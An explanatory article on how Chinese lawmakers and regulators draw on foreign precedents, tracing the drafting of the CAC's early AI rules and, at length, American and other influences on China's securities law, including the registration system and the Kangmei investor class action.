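# How China's regulators draw on foreign precedents when governing emerging technology

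## What does it mean for a regulator to borrow from abroad?

Chinese lawmakers have written most of the country's modern economic law since the late 1970s, and they have often begun by looking at how other countries do it. They looked mainly to the United States for stock markets, to the European Union for monopolies, and to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for personal data. Artificial intelligence fits this history less easily because China wrote some binding AI rules before any other country did, so its drafters may have had no foreign precedent to copy. It is least clear whether they have one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

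The answer depends on what counts as a model, and on what counts as proof that a drafter used it.

### Transplant, transfer and diffusion

A legal transplant is a rule or institution that lawmakers move from one country's legal system into another's. *From Legal Transplants to Policy Irritants*, an article in the American Journal of Comparative Law, counts institutions that one country forced on another as transplants, along with those adopted by choice.

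Policy transfer covers any use of knowledge about another country's policies in making one's own, whether or not anyone copies a text. Suppose an official spends a month with a foreign competition authority and comes home convinced that fines should rise with a company's turnover. If the official's agency then adopts such fines, that is policy transfer, even if the new rule copies no foreign wording. A template is a foreign rule or regime complete enough for a regulator to adapt instead of designing its own. A country can learn a great deal from abroad even in a field where no template exists.

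Diffusion is the spread of a policy across many countries. Researchers usually explain it by four mechanisms. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) describes historical cases that fit three of them. The example below for the other mechanism, competition, is generic.

- Learning: a government studies how a rule works elsewhere and adopts it for the results it expects. Japanese drafters in the late nineteenth century worked first from French law, then chose German law as the main model for their civil code and left room in it for local custom.
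- Imitation: a government copies a model with little thought about how it works. Colombia took over the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly.
- Competition: a government matches a rival's rule for fear of losing business. One country cuts its corporate tax and its neighbour follows.
- Coercion: a stronger power imposes the rule. Japan enacted its own codes in Korea and Taiwan when it ruled them as colonies.

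Real cases mix these mechanisms. The Brussels effect, which is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU through companies that apply them everywhere or governments that imitate them, can involve several at once. The mechanism also affects who gets the credit. *Beyond Legal Transplant*, an article on China's antitrust law, disputes the view that the law was essentially an EU export. It gives China more of the credit, describing a process that started from domestic aims, in which China was "shopping around" among foreign sources and adapting what it found to local conditions.

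### Do rules travel, or only words?

The transplant metaphor dates from 1974. According to *Rechtstransplantate als Instrument der Rechtsreform und -transformation*, a German study of the subject, the comparative lawyers Otto Kahn-Freund and Alan Watson introduced it almost simultaneously, and Kahn-Freund remarked on its unpleasant medical associations. Watson's version became the famous one. In *Legal Transplants*, Watson (1974) attacked the common belief that a society's law grows out of that society. His evidence came mainly from legal history, especially the many European systems that adopted the Roman law of the emperor Justinian centuries later, in very different conditions. He concluded that rules move easily between societies and that law ordinarily changes by borrowing.

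Pierre Legrand replied in 1997 with an article called *The Impossibility of "Legal Transplants"*. He argued that a rule includes both its wording and the meaning that lawyers, judges and citizens in a particular culture give to that wording. When another country adopts the text, readers there give it a meaning of their own, so in his view the rule itself cannot be transplanted.

Watson and Legrand disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Watson replied that he had long held that a transplanted rule is not the same as it was in its previous home. He claimed only that rules, institutions, concepts and structures move, not that the "spirit" of a legal system moves with them. He suspected that he and Legrand were using "transplant" in different senses, and this seems right. Watson was asking where a text came from, while Legrand was asking what it does once it has arrived. A Chinese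 rule can therefore have a plainly foreign source and still operate in a thoroughly Chinese way.

China has older examples of the gap. In the early twentieth century it imported the limited liability company, a firm whose owners can lose only what they put in. Berkowitz and colleagues, drawing on historical research, note that many businesses adopted the label but remained unincorporated family firms that raised little money from outsiders. In 2014, China abolished the minimum capital that a company's founders had to pay in, explicitly using the American Revised Model Business Corporation Act as a reference. In the United States, shareholders who think a founder's contribution was overvalued can go to court afterwards. Deleting the Chinese requirement brings the Chinese text closer to the American one but doesn't create the lawsuits on which the American approach relies.

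Berkowitz and colleagues tried to measure how much it matters how a country acquires its law. Earlier economists had argued that a country's legal family (English, French, German or Scandinavian) shapes how well its law protects investors. Berkowitz and colleagues sorted the same 49 non-socialist countries by how they had acquired their formal legal order. Ten had developed it largely by themselves, and the other 39 had received it from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. The researchers classed 11 of those 39 as "receptive", because they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because their population already knew its basic principles, and the remaining 28 as "unreceptive".

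The authors then combined five ratings, among them the efficiency of the courts and the absence of corruption, into one index of "legality", or how well legal institutions work in practice. Their main estimate comes to:

legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (unreceptive) − 2.1 (French family) + 4.3 (OECD member)

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the country and 0 if it does not. The OECD is a group of mostly rich economies. An unreceptive start is associated with legality about 0.70 standard deviations lower, compared with 0.48 for French law. The receptive countries' scores were not statistically different from those of countries that had made their own law. The effect on income came entirely through legality. Colombia, where income was $1,400 a head in 1994, would have had an estimated $3,785 a head if it had been a receptive country.

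That last figure is hard to support with only 49 data points. Four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the 21 receptive ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of a bad transplant from whatever else kept a country poor. Classifying countries as receptive or unreceptive also requires judgement. Australia and Canada count as receptive because British settlers brought their law with them, while Hong Kong and Singapore, whose commercial courts have a strong reputation, count as unreceptive. Mainland China is not in the sample, and the study concerns whole legal systems, whereas Chinese regulators have mostly borrowed for one field at a time.

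The authors' idea of adaptation applies to China. In their view, a borrower can adapt a law without changing its text much, as long as it makes an informed choice among alternatives. They treat extensive comparative research before adoption as a sign of such a choice. Colombia's lawmakers, by contrast, dropped the Spanish rule that a new corporation needed state approval, apparently without considering its purpose. They restored it at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed theirs.

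### How much does a resemblance prove?

Evidence that one country borrowed from another comes in four steps, from weakest to strongest:

1. The two rules have similar content.
2. They have similar content, and the supposed borrower adopted its rule later.
3. Records show that the drafters studied the foreign rule, for example through translations, study trips or commissioned comparisons.
4. The drafters, or an official explanation of the rule, name the foreign rule as a source.

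Similar rules in two countries are weak evidence that one country borrowed from the other. In an invented case, Arvia and Belmar both require delivery companies to register every drone and report any crash within 24 hours, though neither country's ministry had read the other's rule. Belmar has registered motorcycles for seventy years and has long given factories 24 hours to report an accident, and its transport ministry extended both duties to drones. Arvia did much the same with its aviation law. Both ministries faced the same machine and the same worry, and there are only so many ways to find out who owns a drone that has crashed.

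Dates provide limited evidence of borrowing. If Belmar acted two years after Arvia, then Arvia did not copy Belmar, but the motorcycle explanation is still possible. Unusual details shared by both rules are stronger evidence. Suppose Arvia exempts drones under 437 grams because a local manufacturer makes one that weighs 436, and Belmar's exemption also stops at 437. Coincidence is a poor explanation for the match, although both countries might have taken the number from a third country.

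Proof that drafters studied a foreign rule does not show that they adopted it, since they study many rules that they then reject. A rejected rule can still influence a law, which counts as policy transfer but not as a transplant. Watson's example was the French civil code, whose law on civil wrongs owes much to Roman rules that the French did not accept. An official acknowledgement is the best evidence available, but a ministry may cite a prestigious foreign law to win support for something it had already designed at home. Naming a source for one article is also not evidence about where the law's other articles came from. The steps measure confidence that borrowing took place. Only a provision-by-provision comparison can establish how much a country borrowed.

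A claim that a rule has a domestic origin must pass the same steps as a claim that it has a foreign one, though it is tempting to accept the domestic claim without documents. A domestic precedent is one of the country's own earlier rules or regulatory tools that a new rule reuses. In Belmar, motorcycle registration came before drone registration and resembles it, but this evidence reaches only the second step. To go further, someone would have to find the ministry's working papers, or an official who says that the drone register developed from the motorcycle one.

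### The ranks of Chinese rules

The force of a borrowed idea depends on the rank of the rule that contains it. China's national rules below the constitution have a fairly strict order, with technical standards beneath them.

| Rank | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress (NPC), usually through its Standing Committee | Prevails over everything below it | Anti-Monopoly Law |
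| Administrative regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Binds nationwide; must not conflict with a law | Regulations on Network Data Security Management |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and agencies | Binds within the agency's field; must not conflict with laws or administrative regulations | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services |
| Standard | Standards bodies | Mostly voluntary, unless a binding rule makes it compulsory | Personal Information Security Specification |

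Three agencies issue most of the departmental rules that matter for new markets and technologies. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) regulates the stock markets. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces antitrust law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led on AI. A national committee, TC260, writes standards for cybersecurity, data and AI safety.

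China's "interim measures" bind companies from the day they take effect, although the English title makes them sound provisional. A voluntary standard can also matter more than its rank suggests, because regulators may use it as a checklist when deciding whether to approve a product. A foreign idea that enters China through a standard may therefore change what companies do without appearing in any law.

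### The Party's position on foreign law

The Communist Party of China (CPC) stands above all these ranks, and it set out its view of foreign law in October 2014. Its Central Committee devoted its fourth plenum, one of the full meetings it holds between Party congresses, to the legal system. On 23 October the committee adopted the *中共中央关于全面推进依法治国若干重大问题的决定*, a decision on "comprehensively advancing the rule of law". China Daily's *Highlights from China's legal reform plan* (2014) reported that the committee published the full text five days later. The decision binds the people who write statutes, although it is not a statute itself. It requires any legislation that involves a major change of system or policy to go to the Party leadership for discussion and decision.

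The passage on foreign law comes at the end of a principle headed "proceed from China's actual conditions". In one sentence, it tells lawmakers to absorb the best of Chinese legal culture, draw on useful foreign experience with the rule of law, and never copy foreign concepts and models. Observers abroad paid more attention to the ban on copying than to the call to learn from foreign experience. Hong (2014), writing on a University of Nottingham blog just after the plenum, quoted only the ban on "indiscriminately" copying.

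The formula allows lawmakers to *jiejian* (take as a reference) foreign "experience" but not to *zhaoban* (copy as is) foreign "concepts and models". A drafter can therefore take over a foreign disclosure duty or merger test while leaving out the political theory behind it. *坚持中国特色社会主义法治道路*, a later commentary on a speech that Xi Jinping gave to a Party conference on law, again rejects copying other countries and says China must never adopt Western "constitutionalism", the separation of powers or judicial independence. None of these prohibitions concerns stock markets, mergers or software, and the commentary also repeats the welcome for useful foreign results. Xi made the same point at that conference in November 2020, according to Peking University's *Creating rule of law with Chinese characteristics* (2021).

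The 2014 decision also called for more legislation on the internet, including online information services and network security. It barred government bodies from reducing the rights of citizens or companies, or adding to their duties, without a basis in laws or regulations. An agency that wants to adopt a demanding foreign obligation may therefore have to wait for the NPC or the State Council to provide that basis.

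The formula also affects the evidence officials leave. It gives them a safe phrase for borrowing and a reason to stress Chinese origins. When officials write only that the drafters drew on useful international experience, they repeat the approved wording without identifying a source, so the note falls short of the fourth step. A note that mentions no foreign law is weak evidence that the drafters consulted none.

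## How does a foreign idea reach a Chinese rule?

The best evidence of foreign influence on a Chinese rule usually comes from the months or years before the text existed. The process tends to start with a domestic problem. Officials become interested in foreign rules once they need a solution and someone they trust can tell them how another country has handled the same problem.

The record for AI is unusually detailed, largely because Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, traced the origins of the CAC's first AI rules. He searched state media, scholarship and government documents for the first appearance of each rule's terms and requirements, and talked to people who had advised the drafters.

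### The policy funnel

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, describes a "policy funnel" with four layers:

- Real-world roots: a new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem, and economic conditions limit what the state can do about it.
- Xi Jinping and Party ideology: the leadership's priorities shape what counts as a problem and rule out some answers.
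- The "world of ideas": scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over remedies.
- The Party and state bureaucracies: agencies turn some of those remedies into binding text.

Ideas don't pass through the layers in a strict order, and one can go back from the ministries to the scholars several times. Foreign ideas enter mainly in the third layer, where Chinese researchers and journalists follow what other countries are doing. Xi has personally directed some other policies, but Sheehan found no sign that he did so with the early AI rules. Academics and mid-level officials therefore had considerable freedom to shape the rules.

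### From a problem to a proposal

In February 2019, a Chinese internet user made a deepfake that put one actress's face on another's in a clip from a television drama, and the video spread widely. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) found that almost every early Chinese state-media article on deepfakes cited American research. The first, from August 2018, described a Pentagon project for detecting fake videos. A later one cited an explainer by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan's employer.

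Within two months, after some ministries had raised the problem of face-swapping, a legislative committee amended the draft civil code to ban faking a person's likeness. The CAC wanted something broader, so it asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), led the committee. It held workshops with companies and universities, collected examples of deepfake software, and drafted technical requirements for recommendation algorithms. CAICT usually contributes its knowledge of the technology and the firms. In December 2020, the Party's Central Committee put both deepfakes and recommendation algorithms on its list of subjects for regulation, which gave the CAC its mandate.

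Other institutions supplied the comparisons with foreign law. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance wrote reports on what China could learn from algorithm rules abroad. The research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, surveyed American and European bills on deepfakes in a 2020 report, which also offered regulators the milder term "deep synthesis". A company institute can save officials research time, but it also chooses which foreign examples they see.

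Foreign ideas can also take a longer route, through academic research. Sociologists including Sun Ping, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, spent years studying food-delivery riders whose schedules and pay were set by algorithms. They often cited American work, such as Nick Seaver's, which treats algorithms as part of culture. In September 2020, the magazine *Renwu* used the Chinese research in an exposé that caused a public outcry. In August 2021, the CAC published a draft rule on recommendation algorithms that required platforms to protect such workers' rights.

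Advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had prompted the provision. Because these advisers were involved, their account is good evidence that the provision had a domestic origin. The American contribution came much earlier. It was a way of studying algorithms and included no rule about pay or rest for the CAC to copy.

### Inside the CAC

The CAC has long experience controlling online content but less in-house knowledge of the technical and legal details of AI. Sheehan cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff at ByteDance, TikTok's creator, had to resort to metaphors to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at one meeting.

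The CAC therefore relies on outsiders. More than a hundred experts from universities, think tanks and companies may advise on a single rule. Many give only general ideas or comments, but the agency asks some to write passages of the text, occasionally as members of a formal drafting group. A scholar who admires a European clause may thus be able to write a version of it into the first draft.

Which experts get that chance depends partly on which of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus is in charge. Some bureau heads prefer lawyers and others prefer engineers, and many already have a network they trust. The CAC does not say which bureau wrote a rule, so Sheehan inferred it from the office that received public comments. This suggests that the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, while the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the 2023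 rule on generative AI. An adviser who influenced the earlier rules may therefore have had little say in the one on generative AI.

For the two earlier rules, the draft then seems to have gone through these stages:

1. The lead bureau sent it to the CAC's other bureaus.
2. The CAC sent it to other ministries and agencies.
3. The CAC published it and invited comments.
4. The ministries and agencies saw a revised version.
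5. The CAC issued the final rule, with other agencies as co-signatories.

MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security signed both rules, but SAMR signed only the one on recommendation algorithms. The final version of that rule added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition, which Sheehan thinks SAMR probably requested. A foreign antitrust idea could enter an AI rule this way even if nobody at the CAC had studied foreign antitrust law.

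Standards can bring in more foreign material after the rule is final. TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC, turns general duties into definitions and tests. Its engineers may consult different foreign sources than the lawyers who wrote the rule did.

### Laws and State Council regulations

Other bodies handle higher-ranking rules. For laws, the central body is the Legislative Affairs Commission, the permanent staff of the NPC's Standing Committee. *The Legislative Affairs Commission of China's National Legislature and Its "Invisible Legislators"* (Fan, Wei and Hu, 2018) puts its size at more than 200 people. Most Standing Committee members work part-time and typically meet every two months, so the commission does much of the drafting and revising of bills. Its official duties include researching comparative law and translating legal literature.

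The commission also controls much of what legislators read. After each round of public comment on a bill, it writes an internal summary, which legislators receive without the original comments. If a law professor submits a careful comparison with German law, the commission's staff decide whether any legislator hears of it.

The version of the State Council's procedure for drafting administrative regulations that applied until July 2026 required a ministry to submit supporting materials with its draft, including relevant domestic and foreign legislation and reports from study visits. A ministry could also invite outside experts to help with a technical draft or commission them to write it. Bills that the State Council sent to the NPC followed the same procedure by analogy.

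This requirement shows that ministries routinely consulted foreign law. But because their files were supposed to include foreign statutes, finding one there is weaker evidence that it influenced the rule. The procedure required ministries to publish the draft and its explanation but did not mention publishing the supporting materials.

The CAC's AI rules are departmental rules, which follow a separate procedure. Since May 2018, that procedure has expressly required agencies to carry out Party policy and to report major economic and social rules to the Party committee at their own level.

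### The channels from abroad

Foreign law reaches all these people in several ways, and some leave much better evidence than others.

| Channel | What drafters get from it | Evidence it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Translated statutes and comparative reports | The text of a foreign rule, often with an account of how it works | Dated publications, if the work was public |
| Officials and scholars trained abroad | Practical knowledge that the foreign text leaves out | Biographies, which show where people studied but not what they proposed |
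| Foreign technical assistance | Workshops, study visits and comments on drafts | Project reports by donors, who have a reason to overstate their influence |
| Hong Kong and Taiwan | Rules of foreign origin that already exist in Chinese | Similar wording, which can hide the original source |
| International standards bodies | Definitions, test methods and management procedures | A reference to the international standard, where the Chinese one adopts it openly |

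People with American training helped found China's securities regulator, and the EU gave China technical assistance on antitrust. Hong Kong offers common-law rules in Chinese, while Taiwan's codes draw heavily on German and Japanese law. A mainland drafter could therefore adopt a German concept from a Taiwanese textbook without consulting a German one. Someone who then compared the mainland and German texts would find a real connection but not learn how it came about.

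Treaties can also press China to adopt foreign ideas. Fan and colleagues note that joining the World Trade Organization obliged China to prioritize intellectual property laws. Foreign companies have a more modest route: like anyone else, they can comment on the CAC's published drafts.

The foreign ideas that can be traced in China's early AI rules came mostly through journalists, scholars and corporate researchers who read foreign material and wrote about it in Chinese. This may partly be because newspaper articles are kept in databases and foreign-trained advisers' remarks at drafting meetings are not.

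### Where foreign ideas drop out

Ideology rules out some ideas before anyone proposes them. Few participants will suggest something that contradicts Xi's stated wishes, so there may be no rejected draft to study. Ideology can also change the purpose of a borrowed tool. During the consultations on recommendation algorithms, one expert mentioned New York City's public directory of algorithms used by city agencies, but the registry that China then created covers private companies.

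Timing also matters. Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act while preparing their own rules, but the Act took too long and they had to go ahead without it.

Bargaining between ministries is harder to observe, although its effects show up in the texts. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance*, compared the public drafts and final versions of 25 CAC documents issued between 2014 and 2023. One of the measures was Jaccard similarity:

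similarity = distinct words found in both versions ÷ distinct words found in either version

Two versions of a rule with the same vocabulary score 1. The median score was 0.78 in fields where the CAC probably had firm views, such as censorship and critical infrastructure, and 0.53 where it probably cared less about the outcome, such as consumers' personal information. Drafts also changed more when the bureaucratic setting was more complex, for example when several agencies issued a rule together. The likely degree of public controversy made no meaningful difference overall.

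The CAC never publishes the comments it receives, so Brussee had to judge which subjects were controversial. The sample of 25 documents is also small. The scores show how much a text changed but not who prompted the change. Ministries see a draft again after the public has commented, so a revision could reflect an objection from MIIT or a letter from a company. Still, the pattern suggests that borrowed clauses in data protection rules are more likely to change after the draft is published than those in censorship rules.

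The generative AI rule shows how much a draft can change. The CAC published its draft 132 days after the release of ChatGPT, and critics called it unworkable. The final version, released 64 days after the comment period closed, exempted research and development, as well as services not offered to the public. None of the ten experts who discussed the draft in an online forum that April had explicitly raised the possibility of such an overhaul. Companies and scholars had debated the draft intensely, and Brussee concludes that consultation exposed a conflict between security and development that already existed within the state.

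Outsiders struggle to predict or reconstruct these decisions because they see only a published draft and a final text, with a few interviews to help connect them. By the time the draft is published, a bureau has already chosen its experts and the text has been through two rounds of internal circulation. Outsiders can't see which foreign ideas the ministries removed in those rounds, and they may mistake the ones that remain for the CAC's own.

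Interviews help trace how a foreign idea reached a Chinese rule, but advisers remember their own part best and some have a reputation to build. Sheehan's account shows that someone mentioned the New York directory during the consultations, but it doesn't show that the officials who designed the Chinese registry used it.

### What moved in 2025 and 2026

The evidence that influence has recently shifted between Chinese institutions is clearer than the evidence that they have lost interest in foreign ideas. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, did not sign the first AI rules. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), the leadership asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy after ChatGPT appeared but never announced this role. The NDRC has been the second signatory of key rules since mid-2023. It was second again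 in April 2026, when five agencies issued measures on human-like AI services, according to a list by the law firm Han Kun (2026). A foreign idea that would slow the industry now has to satisfy an agency whose main concern is growth.

Expert committees at the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote some of China's early AI ethics principles, but the ministry has been less involved in domestic rules since a reorganisation in 2023. MIIT took the lead when China put its ethics-review requirements into a final regulation in 2025. A new working group on AI safety at TC260 is developing standards that may give foreign technical ideas another route into Chinese rules.

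The launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 opened another channel. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government, led by experts with strong international connections. Sheehan traces its origin to foreign pressure in 2024, when contacts abroad told China that it would need its own AI safety institute even to be considered for a new international network of such bodies. Chinese specialists argued for creating one, parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it, and the government settled on an association instead of a single institute. People familiar with the arrangement told Sheehan that the association comes under the NDRC.

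Contact between officials is more limited. As Sheehan understands it, the CAC, which drafts the binding rules, has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, adds that American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, which makes its participation in official talks awkward. The US and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. Until it leads to regular contact between regulators, most exchanges will depend on scholars and institutes that can advise the CAC but cannot issue rules.

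Drafting may also get faster. The State Council's revised procedure for administrative regulations, in effect since 1 July 2026, calls for quicker work on regulations that are urgent and limited in scope (Xinhua, *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations*, 2026). If ministries use this route for new technologies, they will have less time to study how other countries regulate them.

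## How much of China's securities regulation came from the United States?

The foreign source of China's securities law is easier to identify than that of its AI rules, because one of the drafters has named it. Gao Xiqing trained as a lawyer in the United States, then helped found the CSRC and draft the Securities Law, which governs how companies sell shares and bonds to the public. On the podcast *Law, disrupted*, he called the American model "definitely the major thing for us to look at".

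But Gao was recalling, about three decades later, the work that made his reputation, and he mentioned several other sources in the same interview.

### From Wall Street to Beijing

Gao graduated from Duke University's law school in 1986 and joined a Wall Street firm. American share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. The Chinese consulate in New York asked Gao and a few friends in finance to explain the crash. Gao later learned that the request had come from the Party's Central Committee.

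Within weeks, Gao and Wang Boming, who worked at the New York Stock Exchange, were planning an exchange for Beijing. American lawyers and accountants and an executive of the New York exchange helped them write a proposal. After returning to China in August 1988, Gao and his colleagues rewrote it in a form that suited officials. By March 1989, the group had a base in Beijing called the Stock Exchange Executive Council.

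The military crackdown around Tiananmen Square that June ended the plan for a Beijing exchange. Zhu Rongji, then mayor of Shanghai, took up the idea, and an exchange opened there in December 1990. Cohn and Miao, in *The Dragon and the Eagle*, argue that the crackdown nevertheless helped the case for a stock market. Foreign governments had imposed financial sanctions, and an exchange could raise money at home while signalling that economic reform would continue.

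The pressure to create the CSRC came from a local crisis, although Gao and his colleagues could tell the State Council how American regulators worked. In August 1992, crowds queued in Shenzhen for forms to apply for new shares. The forms ran out, and about a thousand people marched through the city accusing officials of corruption. Chen (2009) argues in *Legal Development in China's Securities Market during Three Decades of Reform* that the episode showed the market had too many regulators, and sometimes none. The State Council created the CSRC two months later.

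The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) at first had far less power than the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It carried out the decisions of a State Council committee, while the central bank supervised securities firms and city governments ran the exchanges. The CSRC absorbed the committee and gained authority over both the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges only in 1998.

American-trained officials also lost influence for a time. Gao resigned as the CSRC's general counsel in the mid-1990s, and Euromoney's *Reining in the free market* described Western-educated officials giving way to state planners. Gao returned as vice-chairman in 1999.

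### What the drafters took, and from whom

Gao says he collected the securities laws of more than forty countries. He preferred the American ones because the United States regulated its market first and had already met almost every problem China was likely to face. The founders also used parts of a securities law that a Morgan Stanley banker had sketched for Poland, adapting American rules to a planned economy.

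They then read British, Hong Kong and Taiwanese law, found it more paternalistic than American law, and decided that China should start with similarly strict rules. Some of the controls that look most Chinese may therefore have foreign sources too.

Zhu, by then a vice-premier, crossed out an American feature in the first draft of the law, a requirement for lawyers to give a legal opinion on each share offering. Gao told him that lawyers could answer questions that accountants could not, and that because lawyers were rich, investors who sued over a fraud would have more people to collect from. Zhu restored the requirement.

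Chinese regulators had contacts with Hong Kong and Britain as well as the United States. The SFC's *Cooperative arrangements with the CSRC and Mainland exchanges* lists a June 1993 agreement between the CSRC and Hong Kong's securities regulator. In April 1994, the SEC's chairman announced an agreement to help develop Chinese stock markets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stock Markets Come Closer to Reality* (1994). In 1996, a British minister told Parliament that Chinese hosts had stressed how much they could learn from London (Hansard, 1996). Anthony Neoh, a former head of Hong Kong's regulator, later became the CSRC's chief adviser. These contacts show that the CSRC had access to foreign advice, but not that it adopted any particular rule as a result.

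The NPC's Standing Committee passed the Securities Law in December 1998. The law confirmed the CSRC's authority over the national market and allowed investors to sue over fraud. In September 2001, however, the Supreme People's Court told lower courts to turn such cases away. From January 2002 the courts could hear fraud cases, but only if the state had already punished the company. That condition lasted until 2022.

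The 2005 revision of the law strengthened the CSRC's powers of investigation, including its power to freeze assets. *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws* (Xi and Pan, 2017) concludes that the American approach "likely" inspired the agency's growing emphasis on enforcement and its use of procedures resembling a trial, although domestic conditions also contributed. The 2019 revision, in force since March 2020, adopted a registration system for share offerings and a form of investor lawsuit that closely resembles the American class action.

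Company law had a different starting point. In Germany, a supervisory board that includes employees' representatives oversees a company's managers. China put supervisory boards into its first Company Law, which took effect in 1994. Zhang (2024), in *Learning from Your Rival?*, treats them as the clearest sign of German influence, but notes that Chinese scholars and practitioners know very little about how German supervisory boards operate. In 2001, the CSRC also required listed companies to appoint independent directors, as American companies do, which gave each company two sets of monitors. The Company Law's 2023 revision lets companies replace the supervisory board with an audit committee of directors, much as in the United States.

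The table below lists several narrower rules that also resemble foreign ones. Zhang discusses the first two, and a Chinese law firm discusses the others in Chambers' *Collective Redress & Class Actions 2025* (2025).

| Chinese rule | Suggested source | What differs in China |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from fraud claims for forecasts that carry proper warnings (2022) | United States | Little of substance |
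| Limits on how fast insiders may sell shares (2017) | United States | American insiders can sell more by registering the sale, but Chinese insiders have no such option |
| Lawsuits by representatives of investors who choose to join (1991) | Japan, Britain and the United States | The court can appoint representatives if the investors fail to elect them |
| Model judgments, which settle the common questions in many similar cases | Mainly Germany | The court can start the procedure itself |

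For these rules, the evidence comes mostly from specialists who compared the texts. It is weaker than Gao's testimony about the early drafts, although some of the matches are close. For example, the rule on insiders' sales has the same limit as the SEC's version, one per cent of a company's shares every three months.

### Approval and registration

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Under an approval system, the state decides whether a company deserves to make one. China's first version of this system gave each province a quota. Later, the CSRC took over the selection and required a company to have made a profit three years in a row, with total profits over those years above 30 million yuan.

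A committee appointed by the CSRC could still reject a company that met the published conditions. The committee had no clear standards, and the company had no right of appeal. According to Cohn and Miao, the CSRC also held down the price of new shares and had stopped all IPOs nine times since 1994, in some cases for more than a year. The system favoured state-owned enterprises, which the market had originally existed to finance. Almost all of China's internet companies listed abroad.

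Under a registration system, the regulator checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know. The SEC does not decide whether the shares are a good investment, and the company and its bankers set the price. If the prospectus is false, investors can sue. Cohn and Miao warn against idealising this system, since American states have their own securities laws.

In November 2013, the Party's leadership called for a registration system. A stock market crash delayed it in 2015. That December, however, the NPC's Standing Committee allowed the State Council to depart from the Securities Law's approval rules for two years from March 2016, and the committee later extended this permission to 2020. Xi Jinping announced a new technology board in Shanghai in November 2018. Officials hoped it would attract companies that might otherwise follow Alibaba and Tencent to foreign markets, according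 to the South China Morning Post's *China's stock market needs to ditch its patchwork rules*.

The board, called the STAR Market, began trading in July 2019 under that temporary permission. The revised Securities Law then gave registration a permanent basis. Shenzhen's board for growth companies adopted registration in 2020, and the main boards of both exchanges followed in February 2023.

In the Chinese version, the exchange questions the company and decides whether it qualifies, and the CSRC then decides whether to register the offering. American exchanges also set conditions for listing, but they are private businesses that compete for companies, while the Chinese exchanges answer to the CSRC. Zhang believes China borrowed little more than the word "registration". He thinks the reform may even have raised the barriers to listing, because it imposed stricter requirements on which industries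 companies come from.

Gao, who filed documents with the SEC as a young lawyer, calls the Chinese system "bogus" and says applicants can wait three years. On the day the CSRC announced that registration would cover every board, he asked a senior person at the agency whether the change was real, and the person said no. An anonymous remark proves little by itself, but the CSRC's later conduct supports Gao's point. In August 2023, six months after the main boards switched to registration, it announced that it would slow the pace of IPOs to support the market, which the SEC does not do.

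The STAR Market did adopt one American practice in substance. It lets founders hold shares with up to ten votes each, so they can raise money without losing control. Such shares became popular with American technology companies after Google's IPO in 2004. The Chinese rules reserve them for directors who have made "material contributions" to the business, and the extra votes end when the holder leaves office. The SEC has less freedom to write such rules. In 1990, a federal court struck down its attempt to ban shares with unequal votes.

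### The Kangmei case

Kangmei Pharmaceutical, one of China's biggest listed drug makers, overstated its cash by 88.6 billion yuan between 2016 and 2018. It also inflated its revenue and passed 11.6 billion yuan to its main shareholder without authorisation. In late 2020, a group of investors filed suit in Guangzhou against the company, its former chairman Ma Xingtian, five other officials and its auditor (The D&O Diary, *First Ever Chinese Collective Investor Action Results in $385 Million Damages Verdict*, 2021).

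The investors began with an ordinary representative suit, which covers only people who choose to join. What happened next was possible only because of the 2019 revision:

1. The China Securities Investor Services Center (CSISC), a body that the CSRC had set up to protect small investors, obtained authorisation from 56 investors. The law requires at least 50.
2. In April 2021, it asked the court to convert the case into a "special representative action", and the court agreed.
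3. The suit then covered every eligible investor who did not opt out.
4. On 12 November 2021, the court ordered the defendants to pay 2.459 billion yuan, or about $385 million.

According to China Justice Observer's *Trial Judgment of China's First-Ever Securities Class Action Suit* (2021), the CSISC represented more than 55,000 investors, about 50,000 of whom were due damages averaging nearly 50,000 yuan each. Most were small investors who had not helped start the case. The court also held the auditor liable, along with the accountant who had signed the accounts.

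The Chambers guide says the Chinese action draws mainly on the American class action, especially in including investors by default unless they opt out. An investor with a small loss has little reason to hire a lawyer or even fill in a form, so a suit that includes everyone by default can recover far more money.

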